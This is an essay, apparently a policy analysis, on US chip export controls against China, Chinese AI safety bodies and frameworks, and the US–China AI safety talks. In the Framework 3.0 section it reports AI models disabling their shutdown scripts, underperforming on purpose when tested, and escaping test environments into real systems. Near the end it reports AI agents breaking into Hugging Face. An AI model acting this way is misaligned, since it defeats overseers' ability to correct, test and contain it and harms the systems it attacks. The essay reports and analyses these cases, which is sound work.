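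BAAI has mattered more as a meeting place. At its annual conference in June 2024, after comments by the US-based researcher Max Tegmark, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute like those Britain and the United States had set up to test advanced models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats this as the earliest sign that China might create one. It also reports that Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

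The listing took effect on 25 March 2025. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation. The bureau wrote that they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. It did not specify which had done what, and it gave no evidence in the notice. The two organisations have offices on the same floor of a Beijing building.

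BAAI said that it was "shocked", that the decision had no factual basis and that Washington should withdraw it, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. BAAI described itself as a private non-profit institution, which is hard to reconcile with Logogram's description of it as state-backed. But state backing would not prove the military charge, and outsiders have too little information to judge that charge. Removal from the list will be harder than being added was, because the American committee that runs it adds organisations by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

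### What the listing forbids

Anyone who wants to send BAAI an item covered by US export regulations now needs a licence. The regulations cover hardware, software, technical information and some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, including many advanced chips. Officials review applications with a presumption of denial. This is slightly less strict than the policy of denial that the notice that imposed this requirement applies to six subsidiaries of the Chinese server maker Inspur.

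Despite the listing, an American researcher can still read BAAI's papers, test its open models, publish a safety method that BAAI then uses, or debate its scientists on a conference panel, because US export regulations do not cover information that is already public. Since 2022 the regulations have also let companies share some technology with listed organisations for work on technical standards.

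A joint test of an unreleased model, however, could require a licence, because the American side might have to hand over unpublished testing software, model weights or know-how. The law therefore lets the two sides agree on what is dangerous but makes it difficult for them to measure it together. American institutions may also avoid permitted work, because checking what is legal takes time and a mistake could bring penalties.

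### Three claims about exclusion

BAAI itself makes the argument about legal barriers. Chen quotes its complaint that Washington had "seriously undermined open cooperation in global AI". Cheng (2025) reports in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* that BAAI also pointed to its part in international safety dialogues. Singer and colleagues, who work in the West, also think the listing could obstruct contact with Chinese safety institutions. This claim is the easiest to verify, since the licence requirement is a matter of law. How much cooperation was lost is less certain. BAAI did little safety research that foreigners could have joined, and neither BAAI nor its defenders have named a joint safety project that the listing ended.

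Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, comes closest to claiming that China is being kept out of the bodies that write tests and standards. She heads the Tsinghua centre where Xiao, who defended distillation, is a deputy director. In a February 2025 *South China Morning Post* article, which Singer and colleagues discuss, she wrote that geopolitical tensions cast a shadow over scientific collaboration and urged the leading AI powers to make room for work on catastrophic risks. The people who write a test decide which abilities count as dangerous and at what level. If Chinese and Western institutes write their tests separately, a model might pass one and fail the other, and governments would have little reason to trust each other's results.

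Fu wrote six weeks before BAAI's listing, and her complaint was about geopolitics, not chips. A government could deny China chips and still invite its scientists to help write AI safety tests. Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a year after the first chip controls, and China signed the summit's declaration on the potential for catastrophic harm from AI. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair, began work in November 2024 without China, although no export control required China's exclusion.

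No Chinese author clearly makes the claim that denying China chips removes any reason for it to follow Western rules. The closest official statement is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity. Among the safety risks of AI, the committee lists countries that use technological monopolies and export controls to block the global supply chain. It does not conclude that China may ignore those countries' safety norms. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar, told the state broadcaster that major countries need to build mutual trust to cooperate on AI governance, but she did not mention export controls in the excerpts published in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

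The reasoning is still worth spelling out. Suppose that following a safety rule costs a company c, and that it gains h at home, from customers and regulators, and a abroad, from better access to foreign technology and partners. It follows the rule if

h + a > c.

Denying chips removes a, the gain from following the rule that comes on top of the domestic gain, h. This changes the company's decision only if the cost of complying, c, is greater than h but less than both gains together (h < c < h + a). If h is greater than c, the company complies anyway, and if c is greater than h + a, it would not have complied even without the denial.

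For chips, a may have been close to zero from the start. Washington accused BAAI of helping the military, not of doing unsafe research, so no amount of safety work would have answered the charge. The US government also did not offer Chinese developers chips in exchange for safety testing. A critic can fairly object to the lack of such an incentive, but it is harder to argue that the controls removed one.

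### What Chinese companies and institutes did

Chinese institutions took more steps towards shared safety norms as the chip controls tightened, which is the opposite of what we would expect if denying China chips drove it away from those norms.

| Period | American restriction | Chinese step on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Washington expands the chip controls | China signs the Bletchley declaration |
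| December 2024 | Washington revises the chip controls again | 17 companies sign domestic safety commitments |
| January–February 2025 | Washington puts Zhipu on the Entity List | 01.AI and MiniMax sign international commitments; CnAISDA launches |
| March–September 2025 | Washington puts BAAI on the Entity List | CnAISDA hosts a safety session in Shanghai; TC260 issues Framework 2.0 |

The timing does not show that the restrictions encouraged these steps, because AI was becoming more capable over the same period, which gave everyone more reason to think about safety.

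At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join leading Western developers in promising to set risk thresholds and to act when a model crossed them. Eight months later, the US government added it to the Entity List (Federal Register, 2025). 01.AI and MiniMax still signed the commitments the following month, at the Paris AI summit, although Zhipu's listing could have led them to conclude that signing earned no goodwill.

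In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the domestic version, which was organised by an industry alliance under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, found its language strikingly similar to that of the Seoul commitments. Both sets of signatories promise to red-team their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can do and give staff responsibility for safety. On paper, Chinese companies were following an international norm that Western developers had helped to write.

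AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed commitments in Seoul or Paris had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of domestic commitments. This fits the idea that Chinese companies saw little point in complying, but Zhipu published no safety framework in the eight months between signing in Seoul and being added to the US Entity List. Companies elsewhere also complied unevenly.

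There were more recent signs of change in the autumn of 2026. According to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, and Moonshot limited what its Kimi models would do in offensive hacking. Z.ai was still on the Entity List at the time. Releasing a model in stages gives a developer time to find dangerous uses before everyone has access, and Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview.

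The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, is weaker than its foreign counterparts but unusually outspoken. It launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 as China's version of an AI safety institute. It is a network of existing bodies, including BAAI, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff or budget, while Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Its website was only in English, and its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name.

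CnAISDA's founding text nevertheless calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India, which had free access to the best chips, had announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. By this measure, CnAISDA was closer than the French and Indian institutes to the original British and American idea of a safety institute.

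Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. If so, Beijing responded to its absence from the institutes' network by creating a body that could apply to join. Four months after BAAI's listing, CnAISDA hosted the first session on AI safety in the main programme of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

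China has also been included in some international work on AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an attempt to establish what scientists agree on about AI risks, lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its contributors. Its predecessor had a Chinese member on its advisory panel and a Chinese senior adviser. According to China Daily, the 2026 edition also describes the 17 companies' commitments and Framework 2.0.

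### China's safety framework

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, a second a year later and a third on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), it wrote the third version with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework is not binding, but Wen expects regulators to use it as a benchmark.

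Much of Framework 3.0 would be familiar to a Western safety researcher. TC260 warns that AI systems are starting to improve themselves, and that the technology may develop faster than people can foresee or control. It describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that escaped their test environment and broke into real computer systems. Singer and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have also reported deception and evasion of oversight in AI systems. TC260 wants monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and calls for research towards agreed norms on catastrophic risk.

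TC260 is more cautious about open-weight models than some of China's advocates are. Fu argued in her article that open models are safer in one respect, because outsiders can spot problems. TC260 accepts that closed models are hard for outsiders to check, but it also warns that users can strip out an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy.

Chinese norms diverge in other respects. TC260 treats the output of illegal information as a safety failure, and Chinese law forbids much political speech. TC260 also calls the promotion of AI innovation the first priority and wants the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, to play a leading part in governance. By classing export controls as a safety risk, it turns a trade dispute into a safety dispute. According to DataGuidance, TC260 had already included chip export controls among the supply risks in its 2024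 framework, before BAAI's listing.

On catastrophic risk, the companies' commitments follow Western norms closely, and the framework reflects much the same fears in a Chinese regulatory setting. The differences are mainly about political content and who should set the rules. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government "than people might assume", as quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Practice is harder to compare. A developer can copy a commitment quickly, but testing a model properly takes staff, chips and a willingness to delay its release.

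### The domestic explanation

A Western supporter of denial can reply that chip access has little effect on Chinese safety practice, which depends on domestic politics and commerce. Chinese regulation fits that reply well. The 2023 rules on generative AI mainly concerned politically sensitive content, and regulators softened the draft when the government wanted economic growth after the pandemic lockdowns. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of a supervision system for AI safety, in a passage that also covered pandemics and cybersecurity. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributed the change in official thinking largely to the technology's progress and partly to Chinese groups that had pressed the leadership on the issue.

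China's rules on AI companions are an example. The final version dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet and banned virtual partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Industry and parents seem to have shaped the outcome, and neither was concerned with Nvidia's export licences. The response to AI agents followed a similar course in early 2026. The open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly in China, people forwarded a warning about it more than 100,000 times on WeChat, and official bodies then issued security guidance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

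McGuire is more sceptical. He says that cooperation will be necessary in the long run, but that China has little willingness to make strong international commitments on AI safety and keep them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. If he is right, denying China chips prevented little cooperation, because little was available. The record of the Seoul signatories supports his view more than the text of Framework 3.0 does.

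Domestic politics explains what Chinese companies do at home better than what they do with foreigners. Parents and regulators in China can get a company to protect children, but they cannot give BAAI an American partner for testing a new model. Chip shortages could also affect safety work directly, if companies cut testing before they cut training. Domestic politics may set the rules while chip denial limits how well companies can carry them out.

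### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

One test would compare companies on the Entity List with similar ones that are not. Let L be the average number of safety evaluations that listed companies publish for each model, U the same average for unlisted ones, and 0 and 1 the periods before and after the listings. The effect of being listed is then roughly

E = (L₁ − L₀) − (U₁ − U₀).

E should be negative if listing drives companies away from safety norms, and near zero if domestic pressures determine whether companies follow them. Z.ai's staged release suggests that E is not strongly negative, but Z.ai is only one company. Washington also chooses which companies to list, so they may differ from unlisted companies in other ways. And because the chip controls affect all Chinese developers, this comparison would miss any harm the controls do to listed and unlisted companies alike.

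Looser controls would better test whether denying China chips has held back safety work. If the H200s Washington has approved arrive in large numbers and Chinese companies start publishing more evaluations without a new order from Beijing, that would support the view that it has. If the companies use all the new chips to train larger models, that would support the domestic explanation.

Foreign institutes could learn something sooner by inviting Chinese institutes to a joint test that needs no American licence, such as one on an open-weight model. Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations before, and Singapore has already worked with BAAI. If Chinese institutes accepted and published what they found, exclusion would look like the main obstacle to their taking part. If they refused and cited the chip controls, that would be the first good evidence that denying China chips has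 removed their reason to take part, though Beijing might cite the controls for a decision it had made on other grounds.

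## Should export controls be called AI safety?

A joint test is possible only if researchers trust each other enough to arrange it. Zilan Qian, a programme associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that Americans damage that trust when they describe chip controls as AI safety. Qian's essay in The Wire China, *Bridge or Border*, makes the related argument that forcing scientists to choose between the United States and China will leave the world less able to withstand shared threats.

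Qian wrote a post titled "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". An American who works on export controls and writes for the newsletter Silicon Ranch replied with "Export Controls Are AI Safety".

### Qian's objection

Qian's central claim, as the reply summarises it, is that export controls are not AI safety, and that Americans who confuse the two set back safety in China and abroad. The confusion leads them to blunder with Chinese colleagues, which makes it harder to work together on other safety problems.

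In Qian's anecdotes, AI researchers told Chinese nationals about their work on export controls, or assumed that they approved of it. She asks why people "so naturally think a person from China will help" with such research, and quotes a Chinese saying, "your butt decides your head", which means that people's opinions depend on their position. An American may see the request as an invitation to work on a common problem, but the Chinese researcher would be helping a foreign government hold back companies at home, some of which may employ friends or former classmates.

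Others had complained about how safety advocates talk about China. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* grew out of an email to the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, about its 15 August 2023 newsletter. The sender thought the newsletter's coverage of the rivalry encouraged readers to think in terms of conflict. Qian's objection is narrower and concerns only one policy and the name people give it.

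### The Silicon Ranch reply

The Silicon Ranch writer accepts that the blunders happen and blames them on a faulty chain of reasoning:

1. AI safety aims to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and everyone wants that.
2. Existential risk grows as powerful AI spreads, and export controls limit the spread.
3. Export controls therefore reduce existential risk, so everyone should support them.

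The writer agrees with all of this except the last clause, which leaves out "who gets to hold the keys". People can agree that only a few should control powerful AI and still disagree about who those few should be. Controls divide people into winners with chips and losers without them, so Americans "absolutely should not expect" Chinese researchers to help. The writer still considers the controls a safety measure, but thinks this is a reason to explain them better. The writer adds that Chinese observers can easily mistake them for a pure national security policy, because China hawks and protectionists support them too.

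The two also disagree about engagement. The writer grants that containment makes engagement somewhat harder, but argues that the United States can do both, partly because different people work on each. The US government and the think tank RAND work on controls, while METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, and Concordia AI work with Chinese developers. The writer also calls it condescending to suppose that Chinese companies would take no safety measures without Western help. The writer ranks controls combined with engagement first, controls alone second and engagement alone last.

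Events partly support this. On 10 March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University to compare the two countries' rules for frontier models, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. In October, Beijing proposed its own export controls while the two governments were making progress on AI safety talks, PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reported. But the division of labour is less clear-cut than the writer suggests. Washington put BAAI, a meeting place for safety researchers, on the Entity List, and The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that this would make it harder for countries to combat AI's risks together.

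The writer compares the policy to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on reactor safety and waste. This comparison makes the chip controls look better than they are. Countries without nuclear weapons signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. China made no such agreement over chips. The treaty also recognises China as one of five nuclear powers, whereas the analogy puts it among the countries barred from having nuclear weapons.

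The writer's largest concession is to agree with Qian that stopping China from developing frontier models hampers engagement unnecessarily, because current models seem "well below the threshold" for danger. The writer would therefore ban all chip sales but give Chinese companies broad access to American cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous work. Washington did nearly the opposite in November 2026, when it extended licensing to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. The writer's judgement of the danger looks dated since Mythos Preview and the Z.ai model that matched its hacking skills.

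The cloud proposal shows how far this argument is from Amodei's, which aims to buy time. With broad access to rented chips, Chinese developers could train much better models, and the American lead would shrink. In exchange, Washington could watch their work and cut them off. The Silicon Ranch writer's aim is control over who can use large amounts of compute. Someone who calls export controls "AI safety" could mean either aim.

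### Whether the controls lower the risk

Safety advocates were debating this question within a week of the first controls. Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh (2022), raised it in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Clare saw reasons why the controls could raise or lower the risk of war. Economic separation could make war more likely by reducing what each country would lose from it. But if the danger is greatest when one power overtakes another, delaying China's rise could make war less likely.

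A commenter called aogara predicted that the controls would slow Chinese AI "by a few years", which now looks wrong. In a 2024 interview, Sihao Huang estimated that Chinese language models were 1.5 to 2 years behind (summarised in Rodriguez (2024), *Sihao Huang on the risk that US–China AI competition leads to war*). Most independent estimates for 2026 put the gap at four to nine months. If the controls had slowed China by three years, China would have been more than two years ahead of the United States without them, which is hard to believe. A shorter delay remains plausible. An interviewee on Harvard Kennedy School's website says that American policy has slowed the leading Chinese labs, though it may also have harmed American interests. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, which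 is compatible with some delay.

Other predictions from 2022 had mixed results. Clare thought the controls might eventually produce a separate Chinese AI industry. One is forming, though Huawei still depends on foreign memory. Aogara cited CodeGeeX, a language model trained entirely on Chinese chips, as a sign that China had alternatives. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that TSMC had made those chips and was no longer allowed to. Huawei later got around that ban.

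Aogara also warned that the United States could no longer use chips to press China for safety standards. Washington has never offered that trade, so nobody knows how much leverage it gave up, but chips would probably give it less now that Beijing limits imports itself. Clare and aogara both worried about cooperation on other dangers, such as pandemics. Cooperation on AI has a mixed record. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts that official talks took place in May 2024, when the controls were already in force, then lapsed for two years until Trump and Xi agreed to restart them.

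The discussion's weakest assumption was that no major Chinese group professed to care about existential risk from AI. Aogara knew of none, but a commenter called ofer cited BAAI's 2019 principles, which called for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" and for research on the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The assumption is even harder to defend today because CnAISDA has since included existential risk in its founding text.

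Some safety advocates conclude that controls raise the risk. Alesziegler argues in a series of forum posts, *alesziegler's quick takes*, that if superintelligence may be near, the best response is an international pause, which hostile measures make less likely. If the controls work, they also widen the American lead, which makes it harder for Washington to accept equal limits. On this view, controls make sense only to someone who is confident that superintelligence built in the United States would turn out well and much less confident about superintelligence built in China.

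One answer is that the lead gives Washington leverage, because Beijing has more reason to agree to a pause if it expects to lose the race. This argument would be more convincing if Washington had offered to lift the controls in return for a pause, but China has received no such offer.

Open-weight releases further weaken the Silicon Ranch argument, because they mean the controls can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only months. Whether that delay outweighs the lost trust is a matter of judgement, and informed people who care about the same risks have disagreed about it since 2022.

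### Whether a field for everyone can include them

A measure that hurts one country can still benefit everyone. A reasonable test is whether it applies because of the danger or because of nationality. During an epidemic, for example, a ban on travel from the worst-affected country may slow the disease, and officials can fairly call it a public health measure. It no longer looks like one if the ban stays in place after the infection has gone, or if equally infected countries are exempt.

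American chip controls mostly depend on nationality, so a Chinese developer can't gain an exemption by testing its models well, and an American developer can buy as many chips as it can afford even if it tests badly. A defender could reply that nationality is a proxy for danger, because Washington can hold companies to account in the US but not in China. That reply would be stronger if Washington required American developers to test their models for safety.

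Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* discusses a book by Mario Daniels and John Krige, who describe how the United States used export controls at the height of the Cold War to secure "lead-times" over the Soviet Union. Buying time for alignment would be a new use for a lead that the US government has long wanted for military reasons.

Other forms of export control can pass the test. ChinaTalk reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model, apparently because of worries about a jailbreak, and the model went offline. The order still singled out foreigners, but it responded to a fault in an American product, and the department later lifted it. Beijing's October draft would also restrict exports partly based on what a model can do. According to China Money Network's *China's Proposal to Restrict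 Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026), it may cover models with certain capabilities or more than two trillion parameters. Since Beijing defends the draft partly on safety grounds, Chinese officials cannot easily argue that export controls are never about safety.

The Silicon Ranch writer would also widen the meaning of AI safety to cover harm that users do on purpose, including human rights abuses. The chip controls then fit the term more easily, since one of their aims is to hinder surveillance by authoritarian governments. But the wider definition also commits the field to a position against the Chinese government that researchers in Beijing cannot publicly share. The Chinese government has widened the meaning of safety in its own way. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are "fundamentally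 unsafe" by the standards of freer societies.

### What the word costs in China

Translation makes matters worse. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. "Export controls are AI safety" and "export controls are AI security" can therefore have the same Chinese translation, and the second is close to Washington's official position. Chinese scientists who study how people might lose control of AI would then work in a field that shares its name with the policy that keeps chips from Chinese companies.

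Lee finds that the Chinese researchers and officials concerned with such risks have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. They also have to contend with officials who understand *anquan* differently. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. His remedies included stronger party leadership and more domestic technology. Scientists who want officials like Chen to worry about loss of control have to persuade them that the concern is more than an American tactic. When American AI leaders renewed their calls to slow development that month, the Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook".

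*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), however, found that Chinese technology media often treat Western safety writing with respect. AI Era, an influential account on the messaging app WeChat, faithfully and admiringly summarized an essay by Amodei in January 2026 and described him as "gentle and elegant", although he campaigns for chip controls. Readers can evidently take a warning seriously while disliking its author's politics. But the business site 36Kr treated Anthropic's complaints about distillation as lobbying, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*.

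Safety work has also continued in China. The podcast host Nathan Labenz attended the launch of a safety hub in Beijing in July 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. None of this shows how officials treat a scientist who raises loss of control in a private meeting. The reply gives no example of a Chinese researcher who lost a grant or a chance to be heard because Americans had called chip controls safety. Such losses would be hard to detect, since people who decide to keep quiet leave no record.

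Qian also has to separate the effect of calling export controls "AI safety" from the effect of the controls themselves. Chinese ministries would object to chip controls whatever American researchers called them, and their 2026 statements on the controls did not mention alignment. The name probably does most of its harm in conversations like those in her anecdotes, between researchers who might otherwise have worked together.

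Even someone convinced that controls reduce catastrophic risk can agree with her about the name. Let b be the reduction in risk that the controls bring, s the further reduction from any political support that the label wins for them, and k the increase in risk from the cooperation that the label costs. With the label the total benefit is b + s − k, and without it the benefit is b. The label is worth using only if

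s > k,

and b, the subject of most of the argument, has dropped out.

In Washington, s is probably small. The government defends the controls on security grounds and has been moving away from the word "safety". It renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by December the international network of such institutes had also dropped "safety" from its name, as China Focus notes. The label may win some support among safety researchers and donors, but many of them already know the argument. If s is small, even a modest k is enough to reject the label.

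People can stop calling export controls AI safety without hiding their views. An American researcher can tell a Chinese colleague that the controls reduce the risk of catastrophe, and defend that claim, without presenting the controls as a shared project. This is compatible with the Silicon Ranch writer's advice not to assume that foreigners will agree, to live in China if possible, and to listen more than you speak.

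## The US–China talks on AI risk

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss the dangers that AI poses to both countries. Some Chinese scholars who take those dangers seriously think American policy makes such discussions harder. If they are right, denying China AI chips offsets some of the safety it is meant to provide, because it weakens the two countries' joint efforts to reduce catastrophic AI risks.

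### What the Tsinghua scholars say

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Centre for International Security and Strategy, who defended distillation in April 2026, turned to safety the following month, just before Trump visited Beijing. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) identifies two dangers that neither country can manage alone, which are AI helping people attack computer systems and AI helping them misuse biology. She also worries that as AI systems act more independently, a government may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and may assume the worst in a crisis.

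Xiao wants the two countries to tell each other about major AI incidents, discuss how to test models, and agree on confidence-building measures for military AI. She bases her hopes on Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from the two countries. She writes that these have continued quietly for several years and have covered loss of control, cyber threats, biological risks and what each side means by its terms. She reports that many experts on both sides have similar fears, but names no agreement that the talks produced.

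She mentions export controls once, in a list of policies that Washington increasingly frames as matters of national security. She objects to this framing, arguing that if each government treats every advance in AI as the other's loss, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult just when both need it most.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao also brings up the controls, in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). He divides the relationship into two strands, one of competition over chips, models and export controls, and one of shared risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and runaway AI agents. Sun thinks the two governments are increasingly looking for ways to stop friction in one area from disrupting the rest of the relationship.

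Neither scholar claims that the controls make cooperation impossible, and Sun's division suggests that cooperation can continue alongside them. Xiao comes closer to the objection that supporters of the time-buying argument have to answer, which is that containment erodes the trust that safety talks depend on. She doesn't explain in detail how this happens.

### How chip controls could spoil safety talks

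A government that reports an accident with an AI system also reveals a weakness. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defended the talks partly on the grounds that they would expose China's weaknesses. She told an Asia Society audience in July 2026 that without the talks, Washington would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chu was urging Americans to keep talking, but her remarks would give Chinese officials who read them a reason to say little. US chip export controls give them another reason, because what an American learns in a safety meeting about how a Chinese company trains its models, and on whose chips, could help close a loophole.

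When two governments are in a dispute over chips, either can also use safety talks as leverage, by offering a meeting on AI risk as a favour or cancelling one in protest. Beijing did this with nuclear arms control talks in July 2024, suspending them because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

The controls may do more damage by changing how each side hears the other's warnings. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a probability p that some AI danger is real. If it is real, Americans will warn of it with probability a. If it isn't, they may issue the same warning anyway, with probability f, because they want China to slow down. After hearing the warning, Beijing should believe in the danger with probability

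pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

The illustrative values p = 0.2 and a = 0.9 show how quickly a warning becomes less persuasive when the listener suspects an ulterior motive.

| Chance of the same warning without a real danger (f) | Beijing's belief after the warning |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 20%, the same as before |

Chinese listeners have more reason to suspect a false alarm when an American calls for caution and tighter chip controls in the same speech. They have less reason to suspect one when a company holds back its own product, because a false alarm would cost the company money. In 2026, Anthropic both kept Mythos Preview from general release and campaigned for tighter chip controls.

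Chinese sceptics can cite American officials' own statements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks with China, reportedly told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026 that the greatest risk in AI was that China would get ahead. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) relayed the *South China Morning Post*'s report of the speech in *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a headline that accuses him of talking nonsense. A Chinese official reading the speech could easily conclude that Washington will care about safety only after it has secured its lead.

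The suspicion is mutual. Bessent said in the same speech that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. On that view, China proposes cooperation because it is behind.

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

These effects are plausible, and the official talks are a way to check for them, because all the talks took place while the chip controls were in force.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first dialogue on AI. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. According to China's Foreign Ministry, the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The meeting ended without a joint statement.

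Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not require either government to reveal anything about its technology, and neither had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision. The United States tightened its chip controls again on 2 December, and neither government withdrew the statement.

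The official AI talks then lapsed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. By July the two governments had announced few details. Chow links the renewed interest to Mythos Preview, which had alarmed officials in both countries. The economic dispute grew in the meantime but did not stop the talks. On 22 June China put ten American organisations, including the rare earths company MP Materials, on its own export control list and barred 46 American companies from government procurement. Guancha described this as retaliation for the Pentagon labelling Chinese technology companies as military-linked.

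### The September agreement

In early September the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. They had a few hours for AI, trade, rare earths and other economic questions, according to an Axios report relayed by Guancha. Bessent had said he expected to cover both open-weight and closed models.

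China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations and said follow-up would continue there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The arrangement helps because He and Bessent meet regularly and their presidents listen to them. But it also means safety is discussed alongside tariffs and rare earths, where negotiators routinely trade concessions. There is no public evidence yet that either side has traded a safety measure for a commercial one.

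Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments instead made parallel announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Each government announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

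The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese announcement calls them the AI Dialogue. The White House uses its name because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has replaced it with "super intelligence". The name does not mean that the talks are limited to machines far more capable than people. The White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026".

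Bessent described the incident channel as a hotline. He wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, and mentioned AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He had in mind a recent case in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers and added that the labs could slow their research whenever they liked.

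That remark also bears on the time-buying argument. The official leading the American side of the talks thinks companies should decide whether to slow down, and the lead over China is least likely to be used for alignment when companies make that decision.

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead attacked a Chinese state bank, Beijing would have needed to know within hours whether an American company had lost control of its software or the US government had ordered an attack. The channel is meant for such emergencies, but a phone call would help only if Beijing believed the American account, and officials who already suspect American warnings would have trouble believing that the attack was an accident.

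The governments left most of the channel's rules for later. A Chinese participant in the negotiations told the CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specifics in November. The account's article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists the missing rules: which incidents a government must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to. The account, which had spoken to participants in Track II dialogues, also wanted the two sides to define a "major risk", since they could hardly coordinate while disagreeing about what counted as one. The account was more hopeful than it would have been a few months earlier.

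### Shenzhen in November

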